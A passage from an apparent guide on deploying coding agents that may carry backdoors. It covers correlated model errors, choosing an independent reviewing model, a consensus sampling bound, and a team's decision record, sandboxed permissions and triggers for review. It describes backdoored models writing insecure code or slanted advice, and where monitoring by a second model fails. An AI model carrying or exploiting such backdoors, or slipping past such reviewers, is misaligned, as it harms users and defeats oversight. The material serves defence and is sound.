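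Models from different companies don't necessarily fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

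These are ordinary mistakes, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the chance of a shared backdoor. Models can make the same mistake because a question is misleading. But near-identical errors like those of the Google and Writer models are a good reason to suspect shared ancestry, which a lineage test could check.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose a more independent pair of models. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately, after allowing for how often each character appeared. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar answers had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was weak, though, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

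A majority vote among many models isn't a good substitute for choosing them carefully. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that lets any one model block an action could catch mistakes that a majority would approve, though it would also produce more false alarms.

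Agreement can apply to the text that models write as well as to their actions. With two models, of which at least one is safe, Kalai and colleagues' method works like this:

1. Pick one model at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each model was to write that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of these figures divided by their average.
4. If the answer fails, try again, up to *R* times, then give no answer.

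The chance of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the chance that the safe model would write it. Suppose a backdoored model writes a particular insecure program 90% of the time, while the safe model would write it once in a million tries. With *R* = 10, the two models together would produce it at most once in 100,000 tries.

The method is hard to use for code because two safe models rarely write the same long program, so it would nearly always give no answer. It also doesn't prevent slanted advice. If the safe model recommends a certain product 30% of the time, the limit with *R* = 10 is 300%, so the method would allow that recommendation every time.

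### The team's decision record

If the team has followed the earlier advice and every check has passed, its decision record should separate what it verified from what it only tested or assumed.

| Ingredient | Verified | Only tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The files match the supplier's signature, and the team compressed them itself | Microsoft's scanner found no trigger, and clean training removed a harmless planted backdoor | A 2% chance of a backdoor |
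| Fine-tuning data | The question file matches its recorded hash, and the team's base model wrote the answers | The programs passed their tests and a security scan | The scan missed no serious flaws |
| Adapter | The team trained it itself | Reviewers found nothing suspicious in a sample of the data | The unread examples are also clean |
| Template, code and tools | The template matches the reviewed copy, and every package has a fixed version | The first isolated run made no unexpected connections | The fixed versions contain no undiscovered attack |
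| Reviewing model | It comes from a different company | A lineage test found no relationship to the base model | The two models share no poisoned data or backdoored teacher |

The record keeps the base model's risk at 2% despite the clean scan, because an attacker could have prepared for the scanner.

The agent's permissions follow from that remaining risk:

- It may edit a copy of one repository and run tests in a sandbox without general internet access.
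- It receives a temporary key for that repository and no other credentials.
- The reviewing model checks each risky tool call before it runs.
- An engineer reviews every change before it enters the main code, and a person must approve new packages, releases and deletions outside the agent's copy.
- The agent may not work on login, payment or encryption code.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The team should therefore start with documentation and internal tools, and consider customer-facing code only after the agent has worked well for some time.

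Any of these events should reopen the decision:

- someone reports a backdoor in the base model, one of its relatives or a model that helped train it;
- a file no longer matches its recorded hash;
- the team changes the model, compression, template or tools;
- the agent tries to reach a blocked address or makes a tool call that the team can't explain;
- someone asks for wider permissions.

The team accepted the 2% risk on the condition that a backdoor could do only limited damage, so a request for wider permissions matters even without new evidence about the model. If the agent does something suspicious, the team should stop it, cancel its key and save the logs before investigating. It should then check every change the agent has made since it was installed, because earlier changes may contain weak code that nobody noticed.
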